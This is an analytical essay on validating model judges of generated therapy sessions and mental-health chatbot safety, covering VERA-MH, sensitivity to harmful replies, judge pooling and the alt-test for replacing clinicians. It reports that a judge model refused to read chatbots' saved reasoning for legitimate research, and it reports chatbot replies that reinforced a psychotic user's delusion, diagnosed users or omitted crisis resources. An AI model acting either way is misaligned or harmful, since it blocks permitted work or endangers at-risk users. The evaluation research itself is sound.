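Better prompts don't remove the problem. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o to make recovery less smooth, clients began to recover at a more realistic point in the session. But telling it to make each speaker respond more closely to the other hardly changed the result. They repeated the experiments with three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none closed even 15% of the gap in responsiveness. This difference persists in current generators, and a judge will miss it if the rubric has no item for responsiveness.

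Other faults look like good practice to anyone who doesn't know the treatment. In exposure therapy, the therapist asks clients to rate their distress about every five minutes and avoids interrupting them while they relive the event. BN and colleagues describe a generated therapist who says "That's a really powerful insight" in the middle of the exposure. The remark sounds warm but pulls the client out of the memory the treatment is meant to address. In another example, the therapist asks for the distress rating incorrectly. A licensed psychotherapist reviewed these examples, but the researchers didn't count how often such lapses occur.

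Their statistics don't fill that gap. The researchers calculated scores for features such as emotional engagement and the handling of avoidance, and tested whether real and generated sessions differed. A significant difference is evidence that the sessions don't match, but the researchers interpret it as a sign that they do, and they treat the lack of a significant difference in distress ratings as a weakness. The only evidence of missed distress monitoring therefore comes from the reviewed examples.

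Raters can catch these faults if the rubric lists them. For exposure therapy, one item could be whether the therapist requested a distress rating at the right intervals and let the client continue without comment. For counselling, an item could be whether the client's improvement follows from something the counsellor said.

### Clinicians sometimes prefer generated text too

Clinicians often don't prefer real text, although all this assumes they do. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions that people had posted on a public website, and licensed therapists' answers to them, then had ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama answer the same questions. Twenty-three other therapists, who weren't told that models were involved, generally rated the models' answers higher, including on whether an answer was professionally acceptable.

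The models' answers were longer and more positive in tone than the therapists'. ChatGPT's answer was the longer one in about 98% of random pairings with a therapist's. The therapists' answers came from a forum, where people may write quickly and without much care, so the result is weak evidence of how models compare with therapists at work. Most of the 23 therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend such a model for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions.

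Shah and colleagues found the same preference for therapy notes, and their study has an unusual feature that helps to explain it. Nine therapists rated notes on 50 counselling conversations, written by other therapists or by one of two models from 2024. They gave each note a general score from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, and also checked its sentences one by one against the transcript:

| Author of the notes | Overall acceptance | Faithfulness, general score | Faithfulness, checked by sentence |
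|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 2.34 | 4.43 | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.34 | 4.68 | 68.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.73 | 4.90 | 71.8% |

The therapists who rated the notes had the general impression that the models' notes were more faithful, but they found the reverse when they checked sentence by sentence. Shah and colleagues suspect that fluent writing led them to overrate accuracy. The models also wrote more, averaging 78.5 words in the section on future treatment compared with 29 for the therapists.

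The preference was partly deserved, since the models' notes covered more of the items a note should contain. It is also unclear whether the raters knew who had written each note, because the paper describes the test as blind in one place but states in another that the sources were revealed.

Claude 3 Sonnet, used as a judge, made the same mistake as the therapists. Its general scores for faithfulness were 4.11 for the therapists' notes, 4.49 for Llama's and 4.91 for Mistral's. Both Claude and the therapists favoured the fluent notes, so comparing their general scores shows the same order and only modest favouritism, with an $F$ of 0.13 for Llama and 0.33 for Mistral. Across individual notes, the general scores of three model judges correlated slightly negatively with the sentence check, from −0.15 to −0.22.

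The measure $F$ can't detect a bias that clinicians and the model share. For anything verifiable, such as whether the counsellor asked about suicide or whether a summary matches what the client said, clinicians should base their reference ratings on an item-by-item check of the transcript. General impressions are a reasonable reference for qualities such as warmth, but the researcher should still check whether clinicians simply prefer the longer text.

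### A check that separates the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions, so a researcher can test them by changing one thing at a time. The researcher would start with pairs of dialogues about the same problem, one real and one generated. CoRPS-Dial would suit this well because its patient profiles come from real consultations, but Li, Guo and colleagues drew their 50 real and 50 generated dialogues at random rather than in matched pairs.

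Clinicians and judges should see every pair without labels and in the same layout. At the end, the clinicians should guess which dialogue was real. Their guesses will often be right. In the study by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, participants identified the sources of both answers to a question about 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 16% by chance. If clinicians prefer real dialogue only when they recognise it, knowing the source may be influencing their scores, but generated dialogues that pass as real may also just be better.

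The researcher then prepares further versions of the same pairs. In one, the researcher removes fillers and transcription errors from the real transcripts but keeps short answers and small talk, because generated clients tend to lack these. In another, the researcher also matches the two dialogues in length. Using excerpts from the same stage of the session can equalise the number of words, but not the length of utterances if the real and generated dialogues don't overlap in utterance length, as in exposure therapy. Excerpts can also leave out a fault, such as a distress rating that the therapist never requested, so the researcher keeps the full versions in the test.

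Clinicians have to rate each version as well. Otherwise the researcher can't tell whether a change corrected the judge or altered the quality of the dialogues.

When judges compare two dialogues, they should see each pair in both orders. If the real dialogue always came first, a judge that favours the second position would appear to favour generated text. Swapping the order exposes this bias, but it can also turn the judge's verdicts into ties, depending on the tie rule.

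At least one judge should come from the same family as the generator and at least two from other families. Here is how the results might look for 100 pairs, with invented scores:

| Version | Clinicians: real minus generated | Judge: real minus generated | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Cleaned transcripts | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cleaned and equal in length | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
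| The same, with judges from other families | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At first, the model judge prefers the generated dialogues, while clinicians prefer the real ones. Removing noise from the transcripts reduces the judge's favouritism by 0.4 points, and matching their length reduces it by another 0.5. Using a different judge makes little difference, so self-preference isn't the main cause. Because longer transcripts also contain more noise, the reductions attributed to noise and length could depend on which is corrected first.

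The remaining 0.3 points may come from polish, the rubric or chance. If $F$ varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for its mean is about 0.3 points either way with 100 pairs and 0.4 with 50.

To test the effect of polish, the researcher can have a model rewrite the real dialogues in smoother language and have clinicians confirm that the content is the same. If the judge's scores rise and the clinicians' don't, the smoother wording is raising the judge's scores. To test the effect of the rubric, the researcher can replace an item such as "asks all the required questions" with "follows up what the patient says", for both clinicians and judge, and check whether $F$ falls.

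If $F$ stays clearly above zero, clinicians have to compare the generated dialogue with real dialogue. The judge may still be able to rank generators, provided it favours them all equally. Researchers can check that by calculating $F$ for each generator against the same real dialogues.

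## Checking whether the model catches rare harmful replies

A model judge can pass a harmful dialogue or flag a harmless one. Raw agreement counts these errors equally, and kappa and alpha don't reflect their consequences either. But a harmful dialogue that the judge passes may end up in a support chatbot's training data, while a false alarm takes a clinician a few minutes to read.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated sessions are harmful, and two judges rate them all:

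| | Harmful sessions missed | False alarms | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 | 20 | 97% | 0.71 |
| Judge B | 5 | 100 | 89.5% | 0.42 |

Judge B catches five more harmful sessions than judge A, but clinicians must also read 80 more harmless ones, which takes about 13 hours at ten minutes each. Many researchers would accept that trade, yet judge A scores better on both statistics.

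### The VERA-MH validation

The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. One language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and a model judge rates the conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, published in June 2026, compared the judge's ratings with those of clinicians.

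The researchers simulated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six licensed clinicians trained on the rubric, and three of them rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. They rated five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected potential risk, asked questions to confirm it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. They rated each dimension as "best practice", "suboptimal" (faults unlikely to hurt anyone) or "high potential for harm", or marked it as not relevant.

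The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items and rated each dimension by the worst fault they found. A chatbot that never asked an at-risk user about suicidal thoughts would therefore be rated "high potential for harm" on the dimension of confirming risk, even if it offered good crisis advice.

The clinicians agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed much less, with single-rater ICCs below 0.30. The specific items and the training probably helped the clinicians agree, but all six also worked for Spring Health and may have shared the company's habits.

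The majority rating became the consensus. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then rated the same conversations on the same items. Their agreement with the consensus (alpha) ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, which the researchers call strong alignment. But each model missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 consensus ratings of "high potential for harm", a sensitivity of 77.4% to 84.9%.

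Picking the judge with the highest alpha would have meant picking the one that missed the largest share of harmful replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but the lowest sensitivity, while GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity and an alpha of 0.78. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### How a judge can agree well and still miss harm

The judges' alphas look good next to the clinicians' 0.77 partly because a consensus is easier to agree with than a single clinician. When the researchers added GPT-4o as a rater alongside the individual clinicians, alpha was 0.76, so it agreed with them about as well as another clinician would.

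Alpha also covers every rating, and most ratings have nothing to do with harm. The 24 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed are only about 5% of the 450 consensus verdicts. The main analysis treated the four ratings as unordered, so calling a harmful reply "best practice" counted no more than calling a suboptimal one that.

The choice of denominator makes a similar difference when the study compares GPT-4o with individual clinicians. GPT-4o underestimated harm in 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, or 4.5%. But the clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in only 322 of those pairs, and GPT-4o gave a milder rating in 19% of the 322.

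Overall, GPT-4o did not err on the side of caution, as it underestimated harm slightly more often than it overestimated it (61 times against 53). However, its most common disagreement with a clinician was to rate a reply "high potential for harm" when the clinician rated it "best practice".

GPT-4o's errors also depended on the kind of harm. The published counts give these shares of "high potential for harm" ratings:

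| Dimension | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 1.5% | 0% |
| Confirms risk | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Guides to human care | 49.6% | 55.6% |
| Supportive conversation | 0.7% | 0% |
| Follows AI boundaries | 13.7% | 3.3% |

On the AI boundaries dimension, GPT-4o found harm about a quarter as often as the clinicians did. Most of the gap comes from replies in which a chatbot told users they had a particular mental illness. Clinicians cited this as harmful in 27 of their 270 ratings on this dimension, and GPT-4o did so in one of its 90. The gap doesn't show in the overall totals, which were 98 harm ratings for GPT-4o and 106 for the consensus.

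Clinicians hardly ever found that a chatbot had overlooked signs of risk altogether or treated the user unkindly (first and fourth rows), so the study also can't show whether a judge would notice either failure. It mainly tests whether judges notice that something is missing, such as a question about suicidal thoughts or a crisis line number.

Agreement also varied with the chatbot being rated. GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.92 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.96) on conversations with GPT-4o, but 0.71 (0.59 to 0.81) on conversations with Gemini 3 Pro. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but the intervals don't overlap. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, since overrating its own replies would lower GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians about them. The clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's conversations, and in practice rounds they had found longer, more complex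 replies harder to rate consistently. A judge that passed its check on an older chatbot therefore needs another check on a newer one.

A model judge can agree with single clinicians more closely than they agree with each other. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were. Ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41 between two clinicians and at 0.49 between a clinician and the judge. If the clinicians' errors are independent, each clinician's ratings correlate with the clinicians' shared view at √0.41 = 0.64, and the judge's ratings correlate with it at 0.49 / 0.64 = 0.77. The judge's ratings are therefore closer to the shared view than one clinician's are, but they still differ from it often enough to miss harmful replies.

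A model can agree with clinicians on most decisions and still misjudge how well a chatbot did. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians checked 30 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers against 22 safety criteria. The model judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the clinician majority on 91% of 612 decisions. Most of these decisions were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation, and only 58 were ratings of how well the chatbot had done. A judge that got all 58 wrong and everything else right would still have scored 90.5%. Sonnet's actual alpha on those 58 ratings was 0.66.

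### Replies to users with psychosis

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* tested judges on a different danger, chatbot replies that strengthen a user's delusions. The researchers had a model rewrite 16 published descriptions of patients with psychosis as first-person messages, and four chatbots replied to each. In one message, the user believed that green shadows wanted to steal his powers, and Llama 3.1 advised him to consider "creating a protective barrier around yourself".

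Two people rated the 64 replies on seven yes-or-no criteria, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their differences by discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.75 with this consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. A jury, the majority vote of the three models, reached 0.74.

Gemini agreed perfectly with the consensus (a kappa of 1.00) on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, an omission that is easy to see in the text. The jury's lowest kappa, 0.34, was for whether a reply encouraged or embellished the delusion, as Llama's reply did. For a safety check, it matters more whether the models missed such replies or flagged too many, and kappa alone doesn't show this.

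The human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the kappas mainly show that the models applied the rubric as careful laypeople did. The rubric is also open to dispute. It counts any challenge to a delusion as a fault, although the paper cites guidance that clinicians should encourage patients to re-examine their beliefs. Every message came from a user with psychosis, so the study didn't test how the models would rate replies to someone with an unusual but harmless belief.

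### Ways to catch more of the harm

Researchers can lower the judge's threshold for flagging a dialogue, pool several judges, or have clinicians review some of the dialogues. Each finds different errors:

| Safeguard | What it can find | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Harm that the judge rates as minor, or flags only in some runs | Harm that the judge consistently rates as good practice |
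| Several judges | Harm that at least one judge recognises | Harm that every judge overlooks |
| Clinicians read flagged dialogues | False alarms | Everything the judges passed |
| Clinicians read random unflagged dialogues | How often the judges miss harm | Most of the individual misses, and very rare kinds of harm |

### Lowering the threshold

If missing a harmful dialogue is $R$ times as costly as a false alarm, it is worth flagging a dialogue whenever the probability that it is harmful exceeds

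$$\frac{1}{1 + R}$$

With $R$ = 20, that means any dialogue with more than about a 5% chance of being harmful. Few judges produce reliable probabilities, so researchers usually lower a cut-off on a severity scale instead.

If the VERA-MH researchers had also treated GPT-4o's "suboptimal" ratings as flags, 260 of its 450 ratings (58%) would have been flags. They would still have missed any harmful reply that GPT-4o rated "best practice".

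*MHSafeEval* (2026) used a low cut-off, counting a dialogue as harmful if the judge rated its severity 2 or more on a scale that runs up to 5. Two experts also labelled 100 client–counsellor dialogues as harmful or not. Against their labels, the judge's sensitivity was 91.5% to 95.2%, higher than any judge's in the VERA-MH study, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Together with the raw agreement of 78% to 87%, these figures imply that the judge also flagged about half or more of the dialogues that the experts considered harmless. This produced few false alarms because most of the dialogues were harmful. If nearly all the dialogues were harmless, the same judge would send clinicians a large number of false alarms.

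Another way to lower the threshold is to run the judge several times and flag a dialogue if any run does. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did this with 20,000 real conversations between users and Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Their judge looked for signs of suicide risk or self-injury, four times per conversation. Ash also has a separate safety classifier, so clinicians read only the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed. The researchers changed the threshold between two batches of 10,000:

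| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given to the user | 3 | 0 |

They raised the threshold because clinicians couldn't keep up. Clinicians confirmed risk in 16% of the conversations they read under the lower threshold and 51% under the higher one. The extra reading found no additional failures, since at least three runs had flagged each of the three conversations in which Ash gave no crisis resources.

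Running a judge repeatedly helps only if its ratings change from run to run. The VERA-MH judges gave nearly the same ratings every time, so running them again would catch few of the harmful replies they missed.

### Pooling judges

The benefit of pooling depends on the voting rule and on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each catch 80% of harmful dialogues and wrongly flag 6% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

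| Rule | Harmful dialogues caught | Harmless dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any judge does | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| Flag if two of three do | 89.6% | 1.0% |
| Flag only if all three do | 51.2% | 0.02% |

If the judges always make the same errors, every row stays at 80% and 6%. Real judges fall somewhere in between. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other (alpha 0.87) more than either agreed with the clinicians, so they probably share some misses. The researchers recommend pooling judges, mainly to guard against a model favouring its own replies, but they don't report how many of the 106 harm verdicts all four judges missed. The number could be anywhere from zero to 16, since GPT-5.2 missed only 16.

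The jury in the psychosis study did no better than Gemini, its best member. The researchers attributed this to the two weaker models outvoting Gemini.

Averaging scores is riskier than counting votes. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three models score 3,000 chatbot messages from 0 to 5 on several criteria. A score below 2.5 for crisis handling counted as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 30.8% of the relevant messages, GPT-5.4 mini 26.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 9.7%. In one conversation the user was holding blades, and the chatbot responded warmly but gave no crisis resources and didn't involve the parent who was present. Gemini gave this reply a 5. The other two judges would have had to average less than 1.25 to bring the mean below 2.5, and the mean stayed above 3. Flagging a reply when any judge fails it prevents one judge's high score from canceling another's failing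 score.

The three models agreed much better on whether a user was in crisis at all, with an alpha of 0.80. Keeman and Keeman consider this flag usable now because the models flagged more messages than a psychologist did, which is the safer direction. But of the 12 messages the psychologist flagged among the 173 compared, Claude missed two, and the other two models and the pooled verdict each missed three. Catching nine of 12 is a sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 91%. The psychologist had helped to design the rubric, and nobody else checked the flags.

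### Sending dialogues to clinicians

Clinicians can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged dialogue, but how much work this takes depends on how common harm is. When individual VERA-MH clinicians had found something acceptable, GPT-4o wrongly rated it "high potential for harm" about 6% of the time. Clinicians gave that rating 24% of the time, so most of the model's flags were right. If only 1% of replies were harmful and the judge caught 80% of them, with the same false alarm rate, only about one flag in eight would be right.

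Clinicians also need to read some conversations that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones can't show what it missed. Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random from all 20,000, flagged or not, and had clinicians read them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Six contained signs of suicide risk or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six and five others, and Ash had given crisis resources in each of the six.

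A sensitivity of six out of six has a 95% interval from 54% to 100%. The sample is more informative about how often a user at risk gets no crisis resources. If that happened in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of finding no case among $n$ would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. With 600 conversations, the upper limit is 0.5%, or about 100 of the 20,000. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 conversations without a failure, or 500 hours of reading at ten minutes each.

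A random sample can therefore give an upper bound on the number of misses, but it will contain few of them. It may contain no examples of a rare kind of failure, such as a judge failing whenever users write in slang. Researchers who suspect a particular weakness should add dialogues that might reveal it, but exclude them from the overall estimate.

Clinicians should also see any dialogue that judges disagree on or that a judge refuses to rate. Models sometimes refuse to process disturbing material. For one analysis, Mock and colleagues had to switch to an older model because Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to read the chatbots' saved reasoning.

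Clinician review can also miss harmful replies. A majority vote records no harm when only one of three clinicians sees it, and psychiatrists disagree most about replies to suicidal users. For the most serious harms, it would be safer to have the clinicians discuss any dialogue that even one of them flags.

### What simulated users leave out

Apart from the Ash conversations, most of this evidence comes from simulated users, who may not talk as people in danger do. The VERA-MH clinicians rated the realism of how the simulated users communicated at an average of 2.89 out of 5, and complained mainly of repetition. Clinicians in the study of concerning replies gave their simulated conversations a higher average of 4.15.

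Indirect hints of suicide risk are a particular problem. The VERA-MH study used simulated users, some instructed to reveal little about their suicidal thoughts and others to speak openly. Clinicians' ratings of openness matched these instructions only 36.5% of the time. When clinicians rated the level of risk differently from what was intended, they nearly always rated it lower. GPT-4o also agreed with clinicians more when the risk was imminent and the user was open about it, so the study is probably least informative about the cases that are hardest to judge.

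A simulated user's behavior also affects which harmful replies occur. Mock and colleagues copied conversations at the point where the chatbot refused a request, then continued one copy with a simulated teenager who accepted the refusal and another with one who kept pressing. When the chatbot had no special safety instructions, pressing raised its failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and by 11.8 for mental health diagnoses. Generated clients tend to be cooperative, so their conversations may contain too few of the harmful replies that a more insistent person would provoke to test whether the judge catches them.

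*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version with more varied simulated users, based on 100 profiles instead of ten. Early simulated users wrote in neat paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the instructions now let them end a conversation that isn't helping. The judge answers up to 35 questions one at a time, starting with the most serious faults. The published sensitivities come from the earlier version, so the new one needs its own check. Belli and colleagues also acknowledge that it's unclear what a realistic conversation should look like, since people talk to chatbots more directly than to therapists.

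Real users can be harder to interpret than any of these profiles, and they may write in ways that a simulated user is unlikely to invent. One Ash user, for example, had a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. Ash's safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code, although the chatbot itself interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

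This matters less to a researcher who only wants to filter generated sessions, because the judge will rate the same kind of text it was validated on. Claims about the safety of real patients require clinicians' ratings of real conversations, but the random sample from Ash contained only six conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk.

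## Testing whether the model may replace a clinician

Whether a model judge's kappa against the clinicians' majority rating is good depends on how closely the clinicians agree with one another. Researchers who want to report the model's ratings alone often justify it with a fixed minimum kappa, such as 0.60. This minimum doesn't account for how closely the clinicians agree, or for the uncertainty in a kappa calculated from a few dozen dialogues.

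A small study will usually find no significant difference between the model and the clinicians, however poor the model is, so the lack of one doesn't show that the model can replace a clinician. Drug researchers have the same difficulty when they want to show that a cheap drug is no worse than an expensive one. They use a non-inferiority test, in which they assume that the cheap drug is worse by more than a tolerable margin and then look for evidence against that assumption.

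*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) applies the same logic to model judges. Its test, the alt-test, starts by assuming that each human rater is better than the model by at least a margin ε. The researcher may replace the raters with the model only if the data contradict this assumption for at least half of them.

### One clinician at a time

Several clinicians, preferably three or more, rate the same dialogues independently, and so does the model. The researcher sets one clinician aside and checks, for each dialogue, whether that clinician or the model is closer to the remaining clinicians. For labels, closeness is the share of the remaining clinicians who chose the same label. For scores, it is the root-mean-square distance from their scores, as in these three dialogues:

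| Dialogue | Remaining clinicians | Clinician set aside | Model | Clinician's distance | Model's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.58 | 0.71 | Model |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Clinician |
| 3 | 5, 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Tie |

Let $\rho_f$ be the share of dialogues on which the model is at least as close as the clinician, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the clinician is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both. The null hypothesis is that $\rho_h - \rho_f \geq \varepsilon$.

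Suppose there are 100 counselling sessions. The model is at least as close on 78 and the clinician on 85, and 63 of these are ties. The model is therefore strictly closer on 15 sessions and the clinician on 22, a gap of 0.07 in the clinician's favour. To test the gap, the researcher gives each session a value of 1 if the clinician was closer, −1 if the model was, and 0 for a tie. These values have a mean $\bar{d}$ of 0.07 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.607. With ε at 0.20, the test statistic is

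$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.07 - 0.20}{0.607/\sqrt{100}} = -2.14$$

If the clinician's true advantage were 0.20, a result this favourable to the model would have a probability of only about 0.017 (the p-value). By the usual 5% standard, the model wins against this clinician. With a smaller ε, the same 100 sessions give a different verdict:

| ε | t | p-value | Verdict at 5% |
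|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −2.14 | 0.017 | Model wins |
| 0.15 | −1.32 | 0.095 | No win |
| 0.10 | −0.49 | 0.31 | No win |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.63 | No win |

If the gap stayed at 0.07, the model would need about 1,100 sessions to win at an ε of 0.10. At an ε of 0.05, more sessions wouldn't help, because the gap is larger than ε.

### All the clinicians together

The researcher repeats this test for each clinician. Each extra test gives the model another chance to win by luck, so Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to limit the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. The tests depend on one another because each clinician also belongs to the group against which the researcher measures the others, and the procedure allows for this.

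The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with

$$\frac{i}{m} \times \frac{0.05}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}}$$

With three clinicians, the cut-offs are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The largest p-value within its own cut-off counts as a win, and so does every smaller one. The 0.017 from the example was a win in the single test, but it is above the first cut-off, so it remains a win after the correction only if at least one of the other two p-values is 0.018 or less, or both are 0.027 or less.

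The winning rate is the share of clinicians against whom the model wins. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5, so with three clinicians it must win against at least two. Calderon and colleagues suggest that researchers can set a higher threshold where the stakes are high.

A pass means that the model is a reasonable alternative to recruiting one more clinician, but it doesn't show that the model is as good as a panel. A study that replaces the average of three clinicians' ratings with one model's ratings loses the benefit of averaging.

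### Choosing ε and the number of dialogues

ε represents what the researcher is willing to give up for cheaper and faster ratings. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They accept other values if the researcher can justify them, and the choice matters a great deal. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and almost none passed with ε below 0.05.

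Clinicians are expensive experts, for whom the paper suggests an ε of 0.2, but it also recommends 0.1 or less when raters agree poorly, as clinicians often do. It also advises considering the consequences of mistakes, so ratings of suicide risk call for a small ε, however much a clinician's time costs.

A large ε can let a clearly worse model pass. In 1,000 sessions, for example, the clinician might be closer to the other clinicians 250 times and the model 100 times, with the rest tied. The clinician is then closer in five out of seven sessions that are not ties. At an ε of 0.2, the model still wins with a p-value of about 0.003, which meets even the strictest of the three cut-offs. The large sample shows only that the gap is less than 20 points. Reporting the gap with a confidence interval lets readers apply their own margin. In the example with 100 sessions, the gap is 7 points, with a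 95% interval from 5 points in the model's favour to 19 in the clinician's.

The test can run with two clinicians, but then it only shows which of them the model resembles more, so Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three. Each clinician should rate at least 30 dialogues, since the t-test may not be valid for fewer. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test makes weaker assumptions and can be used instead. At an ε of 0.2, the best model for each dataset usually passed with fewer than 100 items, and in half of the datasets with fewer than 50. At an ε of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150.

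Those numbers are for models that did well. A model exactly as good as the clinicians, with as many ties as in the example, would need about 57 dialogues at an ε of 0.2, or about 230 at 0.1, to have an 80% chance of winning against one clinician. Correcting for multiple tests raises both numbers.

### Where models have passed and failed

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations, was the only dataset on which no model passed with any prompt. But each conversation had only about two raters, so the "remaining group" was often one person, and there may have been too little data for any model to pass. On SummEval, which contains ratings of news summaries, models passed only when their prompts included examples that people had already rated.

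The dataset closest to counselling was LGBTeen, in which experts answered ten questions about replies to queer teenagers seeking support. At an ε of 0.2, GPT-4o passed when all the ratings were pooled, with a winning rate of 0.75. When each question was tested separately, it passed only on sensitivity, emotional validation and pointing the teenager to supportive people. No model passed on the questions of whether a reply fitted the teenager's mental state, offered accurate information and resources, seemed authentic or covered the whole situation. Each question had only 88 replies, compared with 880 ratings in the pooled test, which explains some of the failures. Even so, passing on pooled ratings does not justify replacing clinicians on every criterion.

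Newer models pass more often on some of this material. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran the alt-test on 11 newer models at an ε of 0.1. Six passed on SummEval, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won against all three SummEval raters. But none of the 11 won against any rater on a dataset of short texts rated for how lonely their writers felt, where the three human raters agreed with an alpha of 0.90.

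Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the alt-test, also designed a version for studies in which different clinicians rate different dialogues. The original test works badly for such studies. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for example, 288 raters each compared only ten pairs of texts, too few to test the model against each rater. The new version repeatedly draws three human ratings for each dialogue, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if alpha reliably falls by no more than a tenth of its distance from 1, so an alpha of 0.60 could fall to 0.56.

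The two versions gave the same verdict for 68 of 94 combinations of model and dataset. Nobody knows which was right in the other 26, because those datasets have no independently established correct answers. A researcher should therefore choose both the version and ε before seeing any results.

### A judge that passes by never flagging anything

Ties make it easier for a model to pass, and safety ratings produce many ties. Suppose three clinicians label 100 sessions. All three call 90 safe and five unsafe, and each of the other five is called unsafe by just one clinician (two by the first, two by the second and one by the third). Compared with the first clinician, a judge that calls every session safe loses on the five sessions that all three called unsafe, wins on the two where only that clinician objected, and ties on 93, so it trails by only three percentage points. Even at an ε of 0.1,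 the p-values for the three comparisons are about 0.005, 0.005 and 0.008. The judge passes with a perfect winning rate, although it missed every session that the clinicians agreed was unsafe.

Something similar happened with real data. In SummEval, 89% of the three raters' scores for factual consistency were 5, the maximum. Mistral, a small open model, gave a score of 5 in 97% of cases. Its scores hardly correlated with the raters' (0.10), but it won against all three raters. GPT-4o's scores correlated better with the raters' (0.62) but were more spread out, and it won against none of them.

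Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answers "5" would meet this criterion. They solve this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. In the 100-session example, weighting raises the gap against each clinician to between about 27 and 50 points, depending on how the researcher classifies sessions on which the remaining two clinicians disagree, and the judge fails. But a handful of unsafe sessions now carries half the weight, and the 100 sessions provide only as much information as 20 to 30 equally weighted ones. A good judge could fail for lack of data, so the sample needs more unsafe sessions.

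Poor agreement among clinicians also produces ties, because when there are many labels, the model and the clinician may both pick ones that nobody else chose. In simulations, Calderon and colleagues found that extra categories made the test easier to pass when human raters had a kappa of 0.4 or less. They recommend using a smaller ε in such cases and reporting the model's accuracy against the majority label alongside the test.

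### Few clinicians, and errors they share

With three clinicians, the winning rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a single clinician can decide the outcome. An erratic clinician makes it easier for the model to pass, because the model can readily beat someone whose ratings are far from everyone else's and then needs only one more win. Calderon and colleagues therefore warn researchers not to choose weak raters, and ask them to report how well the raters agree.

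To compare judges, they prefer a finer measure, the average of $\rho_f$ over all clinicians. It uses the whole range from 0 to 1, but it counts ties as successes, so the judge that never flagged anything would score 0.95.

The test's only standard is the other clinicians' ratings, so adding clinicians makes the winning rate more fine-grained but doesn't reveal mistakes they all make. If they all miss a hint at suicide, a model that also misses it ties with them, and a model that flags it loses. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for this test always gives the majority label or, for scores, the average.

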